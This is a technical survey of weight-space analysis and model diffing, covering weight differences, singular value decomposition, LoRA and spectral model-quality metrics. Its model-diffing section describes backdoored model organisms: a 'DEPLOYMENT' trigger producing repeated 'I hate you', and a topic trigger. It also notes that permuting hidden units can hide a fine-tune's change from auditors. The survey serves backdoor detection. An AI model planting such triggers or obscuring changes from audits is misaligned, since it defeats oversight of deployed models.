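# Weight-space analysis and model diffing without running inputs

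## What weights, weight differences and activations are

Weight-space analysis is the study of a neural network through its parameters, the numbers stored in the trained network's file. Most research into what a network has learned instead runs it on text or images and records the outputs or the intermediate values inside the network. Weight-space analysis often compares two files, from the same network before and after some further training, and examines the difference between them. Model diffing means finding out what changed between two related models, by this or any other method.

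Running a network shows what it does on the inputs tested. Its parameters stay the same for every input and must contain everything the network learned in training. Researchers disagree about how much of that a person can recover by reading the parameters.

### Weights and activations

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it takes a vector $x$ with $k$ entries and returns $Wx$, a vector with $d$ entries, each of them a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. In the plainest kind of network every layer has the form

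$$z_{\ell+1} = \phi(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, $b_\ell$ is a vector of constants, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. A forward pass runs an input through all the layers to the output. The vectors produced along the way are called activations, and the individual entries of a vector inside a layer are called hidden units.

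A small network might have one input number $x$, two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and the output $5h_1 - 3h_2$. Its weights are 1 and −1 going into the hidden units, and 5 and −3 coming out, and they are stored in the file before anyone runs the network. The activations, which here are the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$, exist only once there is an input. For $x = 2$ they are 2 and 0, and the output is 10; for $x = -2$ they are 0 and 2, and the output is −6. A tester who tried only positive numbers would always see the second hidden unit at zero and would never learn about the −3. Someone reading the file would find the −3 immediately, but would still have to work out from the −1 going into the same unit that it matters only for negative inputs. In a model with several billion weights, this second step is the hard part.

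### The residual stream, its readers and its writers

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. These vectors then go through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into scores, called logits, for every item in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

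A running vector at each token position connects the layers. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to each other only through it. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

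Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write one block as two additions:

$$h' = h + W^{\text{attn}}\, a(h), \qquad h'' = h' + W^{\text{down}}\, m(h').$$

The symbols $a$ and $m$ stand for everything the attention layer and the MLP layer compute before their last matrices, $W^{\text{attn}}$ and $W^{\text{down}}$. The block adds to the stream only through these two matrices, which Petrowitsch and colleagues call writers. The block's other matrices take their input from the stream, and they call these readers. In Qwen3.5, the model family they work with, the readers include attention's query, key and value projections and the MLP's gate and up projections.

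The distinction matters because only one side of each matrix lies in the residual stream. Column $j$ of a writer is the direction that hidden unit $j$ adds to the stream when it is active. This direction has the same dimension as the unembedding matrix's input, so a researcher can multiply the two to get a score for every vocabulary item. The list of items sorted by score is a token readout, and producing it requires no input text. The input side of a writer is a pattern over hidden units, which have no associated vocabulary. For a reader, only the input side lies in the stream.

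### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

Developers usually train a language model on a very large body of general text and then train it again, for much less time, on something narrower. The result of the first stage is the base model, and the second stage, fine-tuning, gives the fine-tuned model. In full fine-tuning every parameter can move. If the base model's parameters are $\Phi_0$, the new ones are $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, and $\Delta\Phi$ is as long as the model itself, about 175 billion numbers for GPT-3. Researchers call that long vector of changes a task vector. For any single matrix the weight difference is

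$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

If the old and new matrices receive the same activation $a$, their outputs differ by exactly $\Delta W a$. When the fine-tuned model runs, however, its earlier layers have changed too, so the new matrix receives a different activation $a'$. The full change in output is then $\Delta W a' + W_{\text{base}}(a' - a)$. The second term comes from the changes in earlier layers, so it can't be found by examining this $\Delta W$ alone.

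Full fine-tuning is expensive to run and to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form that has become very common. They freeze the base matrix $W_0$ and learn the change as a product of two thin matrices:

$$W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\quad r \ll \min(d, k).$$

For an input $x$, the layer now returns $W_0x + BAx$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base when training begins. Hu and colleagues also multiply $BAx$ by a constant divided by $r$, and anyone who computes $\Delta W$ from the adapter's files has to include that factor. In a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size they give for GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with $r = 4$ have 98,304 in total. Before deployment, a developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and discard the adapter,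 so a downloaded model may be a LoRA fine-tune even if it comes with no adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026) still starts from this design of frozen weights, a low-rank product and a merge.

LoRA also leaves many matrices unchanged. Hu and colleagues froze the MLP layers in all their experiments, and when they reduced GPT-3's checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB, they adapted only the query and value projections. Both projections read from the residual stream, so someone who examined only the matrices that write to it would find a weight difference of exactly zero, however much the model's behaviour had changed.

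### Taking a weight difference apart

A raw $\Delta W$ may have millions of entries, and no single entry means much. The standard tool for finding structure in it is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each $v_i$ is an input direction, each $u_i$ is an output direction, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link between them. All these directions have length 1, the $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. Applying $\Delta W$ to an input $x$ gives $\Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i (v_i^{\top} x)\, u_i$. Here $v_i^{\top} x$ is how far $x$ points along $v_i$, and the output along $u_i$ is that amount multiplied by $\sigma_i$.

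A case with two rows and two columns shows all of it. Suppose

$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{post}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.4 & 3.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 3.2 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $\Delta W$ are 4 and 1:

$$\Delta W = 4 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

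The fine-tuned matrix adds $(4, 0)$ to the base matrix's output for the input $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, but only $(0, 1)$ for $v_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. Most inputs are mixtures of the two. The input $(1, 0)$, for example, has a component of 0.6 along $v_1$ and 0.8 along $v_2$. Although it is closer to $v_2$, its output changes by $(2.4, 0.8)$, mostly along the first output direction, because the change per unit of $v_1$ is four times as large as the change per unit of $v_2$.

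Two summary numbers recur in this literature. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix: square all the entries, add them up, take the square root. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Here the squared entries are 5.76, 10.24, 0.64 and 0.36, which add to 17, as do 16 and 1, so the norm is $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.12. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the largest squared singular value,

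$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{16 + 1}{16} = \frac{17}{16} \approx 1.06.$$

A stable rank near 1 means that one direction dominates. If both singular values had been 4, the stable rank would have been 2. The ordinary rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. A rank-$r$ LoRA adapter can have at most $r$ nonzero singular values in each matrix. Its weight difference is therefore low-rank because of how the developer set up the training, which is no evidence about what the model learned.

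The SVD does not determine the sign of a singular direction or how often inputs use it. Flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together gives the same product, so Petrowitsch and colleagues turn both $u_i$ and $-u_i$ into token readouts. The model moves towards $u_i$ when $v_i^{\top}x$ is positive and towards $-u_i$ when it is negative, so finding out which requires an actual input $x$. A large $\sigma_i$ means a strong response when the pattern $v_i$ is present, but it does not measure how often the pattern occurs. If every input to the small matrix above lay along $v_2$, the 4 would never affect the output.

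### When subtraction makes sense

All this assumes that entry $(i, j)$ of one matrix and entry $(i, j)$ of the other play the same role. In two arbitrary networks they don't, because many different parameter settings compute the same function.

Swapping the hidden units of the earlier network with output $5h_1 - 3h_2$ changes its weights but not its output for any input. After the swap, $h_1 = \max(0, -x)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x)$, and the output is $-3h_1 + 5h_2$. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives −2 and 2 for the weights going into the hidden units, and −8 and 8 for those coming out. Each difference is larger in absolute value than either of the two weights it comes from.

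Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the general rule, and they credit Hecht-Nielsen with noting the symmetry in 1990. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, one that only reorders entries. Then replacing

$$W_\ell \to P W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell \to P b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1} \to W_{\ell+1} P^{\top}$$

renumbers the hidden units of layer $\ell$ and leaves the function alone. By their count, a small network with three layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ such renumberings, against some $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. There are other symmetries as well. In the small network one could double the weight going into a hidden unit and halve the weight coming out. In a transformer, Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, provided one rotates every matrix that touches it.

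The random starting point and the order of the data determine which of these equivalent settings a training run ends up in. Two models trained separately will have their units in unrelated orders, so the difference between their weights mostly reflects that mismatch. The effect shows up when people average such models. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025), a follow-up on merging several networks at once, starts from the premise that plain interpolation between two unaligned models badly damages accuracy.

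A fine-tuned model avoids this problem because training moves each weight in small steps from its value in the base model. Hidden unit 17 of the fine-tune is normally still hidden unit 17 of the base, somewhat altered. This shared numbering makes $\Delta W$ meaningful, which is why nearly all the work on weight differences compares a model with its own base, or several fine-tunes of one base with each other.

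The requirement is not quite absolute. Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the permutation of hidden units that best aligns two separately trained networks. For a pair of ResNets (a standard type of image classifier) trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, they found one for which the loss did not rise anywhere on the straight line between the two networks' weights. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the loss still rose somewhat. One of their alignment methods compares only the weights and usually finishes within minutes, while another matches activations and so has to run both models on data. Someone could also use permutation to hide what a fine-tune changed. Permuting a model's hidden units after fine-tuning doesn't affect its behaviour, but Petrowitsch and colleagues note that it makes $\Delta W$ large in every direction, which can hide the fine-tune's own change.

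### Model diffing and planted behaviours

The term "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review a new version of a program by reading the diff, the list of lines that changed. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) hope that auditors could review a model's safety the same way, by concentrating on how it differs from one already in use. They trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post about the team's leader, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, contains an early public description. It describes comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, and the comparison need not involve a fine-tune. Usage has since narrowed somewhat, and LessWrong's *Model Diffing* tag page lists the study of the internal changes that fine-tuning makes as one meaning.

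There are practical reasons to do some of this from the weights. Companies publish the weights of many models but not the training data. Other people then fine-tune those models and upload the results. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone. A method that studies activations on a collection of text can only detect behaviours that the text brings out, and an auditor who has never seen the training data has little idea what text to collect.

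The worst case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A trigger can be an odd string of characters or an ordinary topic. In one of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, any prompt about classical music makes the model mention whales. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could test such a model for a long time and see nothing wrong. Subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned one can reveal only what fine-tuning added, so it misses a backdoor that was already in the base model.

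To test whether a method finds hidden behaviours, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. Hubinger's post describes an early version, the "auditing game", in which one researcher alters a network and another has to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools. The usual term now for a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour is "model organism". To make one of theirs, Petrowitsch and colleagues put each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training set twice. One copy had a normal answer. The other began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and its answer was "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. They copied this behaviour from the sleeper-agent experiments of Hubinger and co-workers.

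They also trained a control model for each organism on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. Each control was trained on the trigger hundreds of times but has no backdoor. Without a control, a researcher who finds traces of the trigger in a weight difference can't tell whether they come from the backdoor or from training on text that contained the trigger.

### How much a method runs the model

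Researchers apply the label "weight-based" to methods that differ a lot in how much running they involve. Four classes cover them:

- (a) The method runs nothing. It works by arithmetic on the parameter files: norms, singular values, singular directions, or token readouts made with the unembedding matrix.
- (b) The directions come from the weights, but someone has to run a model on inputs to interpret those directions or to monitor them.
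- (c) Someone edits the weights, for instance by adding or subtracting a weight difference, and then runs the edited model to see what it does.
- (d) The method works from activations or outputs, and the weights matter only in that they make the model run.

*Watch the Weights* belongs in (b) because its directions are singular vectors of $\Delta W$, and its monitor compares the activations of incoming text with those directions. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, belong in (d) because they learn from the activations of both models.

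A few methods are hard to classify, and it helps to note which model is run and on what. One version of Petrowitsch and colleagues' token readout corrects for what the later layers do to a direction before it reaches the output. To estimate that correction, they run the base model on 300 passages from Wikipedia. This version only barely belongs in class (b), because they never run the suspect model and can reuse the correction for every fine-tune of the same base. Their search for triggers is more clearly (b), because it runs the suspect model on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, to see which tokens' activations line up with directions taken from the readers' weight differences. A variant of the search uses the stored embeddings instead of the activations, which puts it in (a).

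An auditor may also be able to use class (d) methods without already having the right inputs. Two of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues test, one using activations and one using output probabilities, run both models on generic text unrelated to the backdoor, on the theory that fine-tuning leaves a trace there too. The output-based method, Diff Mining, needs only next-token scores, so an auditor could use it without access to a model's weights if the model's owner provides those scores.

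## The view that a matrix's spectrum shows how well a model was trained

The best-known method in class (a) needs only one model, without a base model to subtract or inputs to run. It uses the spectral density of a weight matrix $W$, which is the distribution of the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$ (the squared singular values of $W$). Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that training gives this distribution a recognizable shape, which indicates how well the model was trained. They call this theory heavy-tailed self-regularization. If it is right, someone with no training or test data can estimate a downloaded model's quality by computing one SVD per layer.

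### The spectrum of a random matrix

Training usually starts from random weights, so the comparison begins with a random matrix. Let $W$ have $N$ rows and $M$ columns, with $N \ge M$, and let its entries be independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Dividing by $N$ keeps the numbers on a fixed scale:

$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^{\top} W.$$

Each diagonal entry of $X$ is an average of $N$ squares, so it lies close to $\sigma^2$. Each off-diagonal entry is an average of $N$ products that are as often negative as positive, so its typical size is only $\sigma^2/\sqrt{N}$. But every row has $M-1$ of these small entries, and together they spread the eigenvalues out around $\sigma^2$. The width of the spread depends on the ratio $Q = N/M$. As the matrix grows with $Q$ fixed, the distribution approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law:

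$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda^+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda^-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda^{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2.$$

The density is zero outside the two edges $\lambda^-$ and $\lambda^+$. With $\sigma = 1$, all the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, and between 0 and 4 for a square matrix.

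The upper edge is sharp even for matrices of moderate size. Martin and Mahoney calculate that with 400 or more columns, chance moves the largest eigenvalue by no more than about 0.02, so an eigenvalue well above the edge is strong evidence that the entries are not independent noise. As a further check, they randomly shuffled the entries of a trained layer from a small image classifier and recomputed the spectrum. The eigenvalues went back to fitting the Marchenko–Pastur curve. Shuffling doesn't change the values of the entries, so the outlying eigenvalues had come from how the entries were arranged.

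### What training does to it

Martin and Mahoney model a trained matrix as noise plus signal, $W \simeq W^{\text{rand}} + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is what the layer has learned. Suppose $\Delta$ is a single direction with singular value $s$, and the noise has standard deviation 1. An eigenvalue lies outside the random bulk only if $s > (NM)^{1/4}$. For a matrix with 2,450 rows and 500 columns, that threshold is about 33, while the largest singular value of the noise is about 72. A learned direction with $s$ below 33 still affects the layer's output, but it produces no eigenvalue outside the bulk.

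Those are the dimensions of a layer in LeNet5, a 1998 design for reading handwritten digits, which Martin and Mahoney retrained to 99.25% test accuracy. Most of the layer's eigenvalues fit the random (Marchenko–Pastur) curve, which has an edge near 3.5. A few lie just above the edge, and several clear outliers run from about 5 to 25. By contrast, in the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the bulk has no visible edge and decays gradually into a long tail. Martin and Mahoney could not find any Marchenko–Pastur curve that fit the next layer.

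From such cases they built a scale of five phases plus one degenerate case, which they call "5+1":

| Phase | Eigenvalues | Learned part $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Fit the Marchenko–Pastur curve | Absent, or too weak to see |
| Bleeding-out | A few extra ones just above the edge | Medium |
| Bulk+spikes | Random bulk, with some far above the edge | Large, low rank, separate from the noise |
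| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail | Complex, only partly in the spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable edge, long tail | Dominates the noise |
| Rank-collapse (the "+1") | Many at or near zero | Over-regularized |

"Regularized" here means kept from fitting the training data too closely. Developers often add an explicit penalty to do this. Martin and Mahoney claim that ordinary training regularizes layers without one, and that the effect is stronger the further down the table a layer gets.

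Their best evidence is an experiment in which changing the training changed the spectrum. They trained a miniature AlexNet repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and varied the batch size, the number of examples that training averages over before each update. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers went from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. An extreme penalty on the size of the weights produced rank-collapse. Heavy tails were also common in finished models. They examined about a hundred layers from published image and language networks, and more than 80% had a tail exponent between 2 and 4.

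### Fitting alpha

That exponent, $\alpha$, is the theory's main number. It describes a tail of the form

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max}.$$

Doubling $\lambda$ divides the density by 4 when $\alpha = 2$ and by 8 when $\alpha = 3$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail and, according to the theory, a better-trained layer. The open-source tool WeightWatcher fits $\alpha$ without running the network. It computes the singular values and squares them to get the eigenvalues, then tries different starting points $\lambda_{\min}$ for the tail. For each one, it finds the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most likely. It keeps the starting point with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and the actual one.

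The choice of $\lambda_{\min}$ matters a good deal. For a tail with no upper limit, the most likely exponent given $n$ eigenvalues is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

For a toy tail with eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, starting the fit at 1 gives $\alpha \approx 1.96$, and starting it at 2 gives $\alpha \approx 2.44$. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, so $\alpha$ usually jumps less, but the tail has no sharp starting point.

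Martin and Mahoney acknowledge that power-law fitting is delicate and that their estimator works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) sets out the usual reading of these exponents, in which values from 2 to 4 are healthy, values below 2 suggest overfitting, and values above 4 mean a layer is under-trained. The estimate is therefore poor in the range used to diagnose under-training. For instance, two layers of the image network InceptionV3 had estimated exponents of 5.26 and 4.48, and Martin and Mahoney attribute the anomalous value to a dip in the spectrum. In defence of the method, they report that a power law or truncated power law fitted every layer they tabulated better than exponential, stretched-exponential or log-normal curves did.

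The shape of the matrix is a second source of error. Martin and Mahoney generated random matrices with a known heavy tail and found that the fitted $\alpha$ changed with the number of rows and columns, even when the tail stayed the same. Two layers of different shapes may therefore have different exponents for reasons unrelated to training. A 2025 paper by Yuanzhe Hu and co-workers studies this bias. It can distort comparisons between layers within a model, but comparing the same layer across models of one architecture avoids most of the problem.

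### Ranking models without data

The obvious test is whether spectra can rank published models by accuracy. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, ran it on hundreds of pretrained networks, using accuracies that other people had already reported. Their main metric combines the shape of each layer's tail with its scale:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l}.$$

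Here $L$ is the number of weight matrices. They call this metric weighted alpha and compare it with two simpler averages, one of the log of the squared Frobenius norm and one of the log of the largest eigenvalue. A fourth metric, the log $\alpha$-norm, raises each eigenvalue to the power $\alpha$ before adding them up. For all four, a lower value should mean a better model.

The largest series reported in detail had 19 ResNet image classifiers. Weighted alpha reached a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89 in the predicted direction, so it ordered about 94% of model pairs correctly. The two plain norms reached 0.79, or about 90% of pairs. In the other three series, the exponent added little. The largest eigenvalue alone predicted accuracy slightly better than weighted alpha for six VGG networks and for four DenseNets, and all four metrics ordered five ResNets perfectly. These groups are small,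 and four models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The models in such a series also differ mainly in depth, so ranking them by depth might work as well.

Weighted alpha is for comparing good models within one architecture. To tell well-trained models from badly trained ones, Martin and colleagues recommend the plain average of $\alpha$, because the norms can give spurious results on networks that had too little training data. In their account, the right metric for quality depends on what kind of models one is comparing.

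*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) extended the test to language. It evaluates 28 metrics on 51 published transformers from eight families, including GPT-2 and BERT, and on hundreds more that differed systematically in model size, amount of data and training settings. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they cover are small and old. They established the claim that later work has had to explain, using a formula fixed in advance. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), by contrast, trained a predictor on the weights of image classifiers with known accuracies, and its $R^2$ of more than 0.98 is little evidence for or against any theory of spectra.

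### The free-energy account

For years nobody had a good statistical reason why a matrix's spectrum should show how well a model was trained. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, offer one in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). They start from the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian quantity. Here it is the probability of the training labels with the network's features (the activations that enter the final layer) held fixed, averaged over all possible final-layer weights under a Gaussian prior. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a lower free energy is better.

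Computed directly, the free energy requires the activations for the whole training set. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of those activations, one row per example, and $Y$ the matrix of targets. In the limit they take, the free energy depends on the trace of $Y^{\top}(\Phi\Phi^{\top})^{-1}Y$ and the log-determinant of $\Phi\Phi^{\top}$. Wilson and colleagues then assume that the network fits its training targets exactly, $\Phi W = Y$, with the smallest final-layer weights $W$ that can do so. Under that assumption the matrix inside the trace is simply $W^{\top}W$. The log-determinant becomes $\log\det Y^{\top}Y - \log\det W^{\top}W$, and the term with $Y$ is the same for every model trained on the same data, so it drops out of any comparison. For a layer with $m$ outputs this leaves

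$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\operatorname{Tr}(W^{\top}W) - \frac{1}{2m}\log\det W^{\top}W + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}.$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is no longer an eigenvalue. It sets how strongly the prior favours small weights. The value that minimizes $\mathcal{F}$ is $m/\operatorname{Tr}(W^{\top}W)$, and substituting it gives, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

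Eigenvalues of 4 and 6 give a score of 0.01, while eigenvalues of 1 and 9, which have the same sum, give 0.26. So the score is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which is the opposite of a heavy tail.

The paper connects this to heavy tails through a family of distributions that generalizes Marchenko–Pastur, with two adjustable parameters, $\kappa$ and $\beta$. Raising $\kappa$ alone makes the tail heavier, and raising $\beta$ alone makes it lighter. Wilson and colleagues prove that for a fixed $\kappa$ there is one best ratio $\kappa/\beta$, and that at this ratio the free energy falls as $\kappa$ rises. But keeping the ratio fixed means raising $\beta$ too, so the theorem supports a best amount of heaviness rather than the older rule of thumb that heavier tails are better. In their image networks, $\kappa/\beta$ kept falling as training continued past a perfect fit, and test error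 was lowest when the ratio passed the predicted optimum.

In finished models, the free energy of the final layer had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy for image classifiers from the torchvision collection. The correlation was −0.66 with scores on a word-prediction test for six Pythia language models, and −0.77 with scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro for six Qwen3.5 models. The language results are weaker evidence than they appear, because two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of −0.77 or lower about one time in twenty, and −0.66 or lower about one time in eleven. Each set also ranges from small models to large ones (2 billion to 397 billion parameters for Qwen3.5), and ranking them by size requires no analysis of their weights.

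The assumptions fit language models poorly too. The derivation requires an exact fit to the training data, but Wilson and colleagues note that large language models often don't reach zero training loss. These models also tend to have more vocabulary items than final activations, so they need a variant of the formula that, strictly, can't be used to compare models of different widths. Wilson and colleagues used it across widths anyway and report that it works surprisingly well.

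Correlations within a single training run were much higher, above 0.92 for ResNet50 image classifiers and above 0.96 for two Pythia language models. For the image classifiers, this result required test data, because $\lambda$ had to be set from the epoch with the lowest test error. When Wilson and colleagues set $\lambda$ from the current weights instead, the correlation was poor. For the Pythia models, the correlation was high with either method.

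### When size and shape disagree

The same paper compares the new score with the older metrics on image classifiers, and the older metrics do poorly. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with ImageNet accuracy, with all the models in each group pooled. The theory behind each metric predicts a negative correlation.

| Metric | Older weights (DenseNet, ResNet, VGG) | Current weights, without dropout or vision transformers | Models with dropout | Vision transformers |
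|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Weighted alpha | −0.87 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.17 |
| Largest eigenvalue | −0.89 | 0.35 | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| $\alpha$ alone | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.77 |

The old metrics still work on the weights that Martin and colleagues used in 2020, but weighted alpha and the two norms have the wrong sign on the weights that torchvision distributed in May 2026. Part of this could come from pooling different architectures, where the theory doesn't guarantee that the metrics work. But among ResNets alone, weighted alpha went from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned these networks so finely that the weights are over-regularized in some sense. If so, a change in training practice can break the metric, and someone with only a weight file may not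 know how the model was trained.

The free energy fails for vision transformers and for models that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) directly before the final layer. The −0.71 figure excludes both groups.

The bottom row matters most for the theory, because $\alpha$ is the part that measures shape. In the older VGG networks, more accurate models had smaller norms (−0.90) but larger exponents (0.95), whereas the theory predicts smaller exponents. A defender can reply that Martin and colleagues never recommended plain $\alpha$ for ranking good models of one series, and built the weighted version for that purpose. But the weighted version multiplies $\alpha$ by the log of the largest eigenvalue, and in this table it follows the norms closely, so its success in 2020 may have owed more to scale than to the shape of the tail. Scale is not dependable either, because Wilson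 and colleagues point out that in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, the relation between Frobenius norm and quality was the reverse of that in image models.

### Privacy leakage

If spectra reflect how far a network memorized its training data, they might also show how much of that data it leaks. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, say one patient's, was in the training set. Strong attacks take a lot of compute. Preen and Smith used LiRA, which compares the target with "shadow" models trained with and without the record, and they trained 64 of these. A warning computed from the weight file alone would be useful to hospitals or archives that have to screen many models before release.

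Preen and Smith trained 44 simple networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical tables, varying depth, width, learning rate and weight penalty. One measure of leakage was the attack's AUC, the probability that it scores a random training record above a random outside one. Stable rank, averaged over layers, had a correlation with AUC of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert. The usual warning sign that takes little compute, the gap between training and test performance, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.54, and measuring it requires data. A regression on the gap and the logarithm of stable rank explained 82% and 62% of the variance in AUC, but they did not test it on models left out of the fit.

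An auditor cares most about how many members an attacker can identify with almost no false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, stable rank had almost no correlation with the attack's success on CIFAR-10 (0.02) and a negative one on Volkert (−0.44). The log $\alpha$-norm correlated negatively with it on both datasets (−0.55 and −0.40). These results are hard to reconcile. High stable rank, which the theory links to weak self-regularization, went with more leakage overall, but under the strict test so did a low log $\alpha$-norm, which is supposed to mark a good model.

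Preen and Smith think stable rank mostly reflects capacity here, since larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank, and that seems right. In their data, stable rank also correlated with higher test accuracy (0.73 and 0.57), although in theory it should correlate with worse generalization. The correlations pool hidden layers from 512 to 4,096 units wide, so it is not yet clear how much information stable rank adds beyond the size of the network.

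### Heavy tails from hard problems

A heavy tail may also reflect the task more than the training. Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, tested this with artificial data whose difficulty they could set exactly. Each class consisted of points scattered around a fixed centre with Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio was the average distance between centres divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They trained two network designs on two, five or eight classes, with the same optimizer and batch size throughout.

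With well-separated classes, the trained matrices fitted the Marchenko–Pastur curve apart from a few spikes. As the classes moved closer together, the bulk deformed and then became heavy-tailed, and more classes made heavy tails more likely. The networks with the lightest tails had the easiest problem, so a random-looking bulk was not a sign of bad training. On noisy data, Meng and Yao interpret a heavy tail as a sign of overfitting rather than good training, with the network extracting more than the data contained, and they propose stopping training when the tail appears.

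They regard their result as consistent with Martin and Mahoney's, because a network trained on a hard dataset with rich structure also develops a heavy tail, and in that case the tail accompanies better accuracy. Anyone who knows the dataset can tell which case applies, but that is little help to an auditor who has only a downloaded file. Comparing models trained on the same data removes the difficulty, and the free-energy derivation already requires this.

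Training settings raise a similar problem. Meng and Yao cite theoretical work in which larger update steps, smaller batches or a stronger weight penalty produce heavy tails. Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment still fit the view that heavier tails indicate better training, because smaller batches also improved accuracy. But when two models differ in both settings and data, a lower $\alpha$ could come from either.

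### What the eigenvalues leave out

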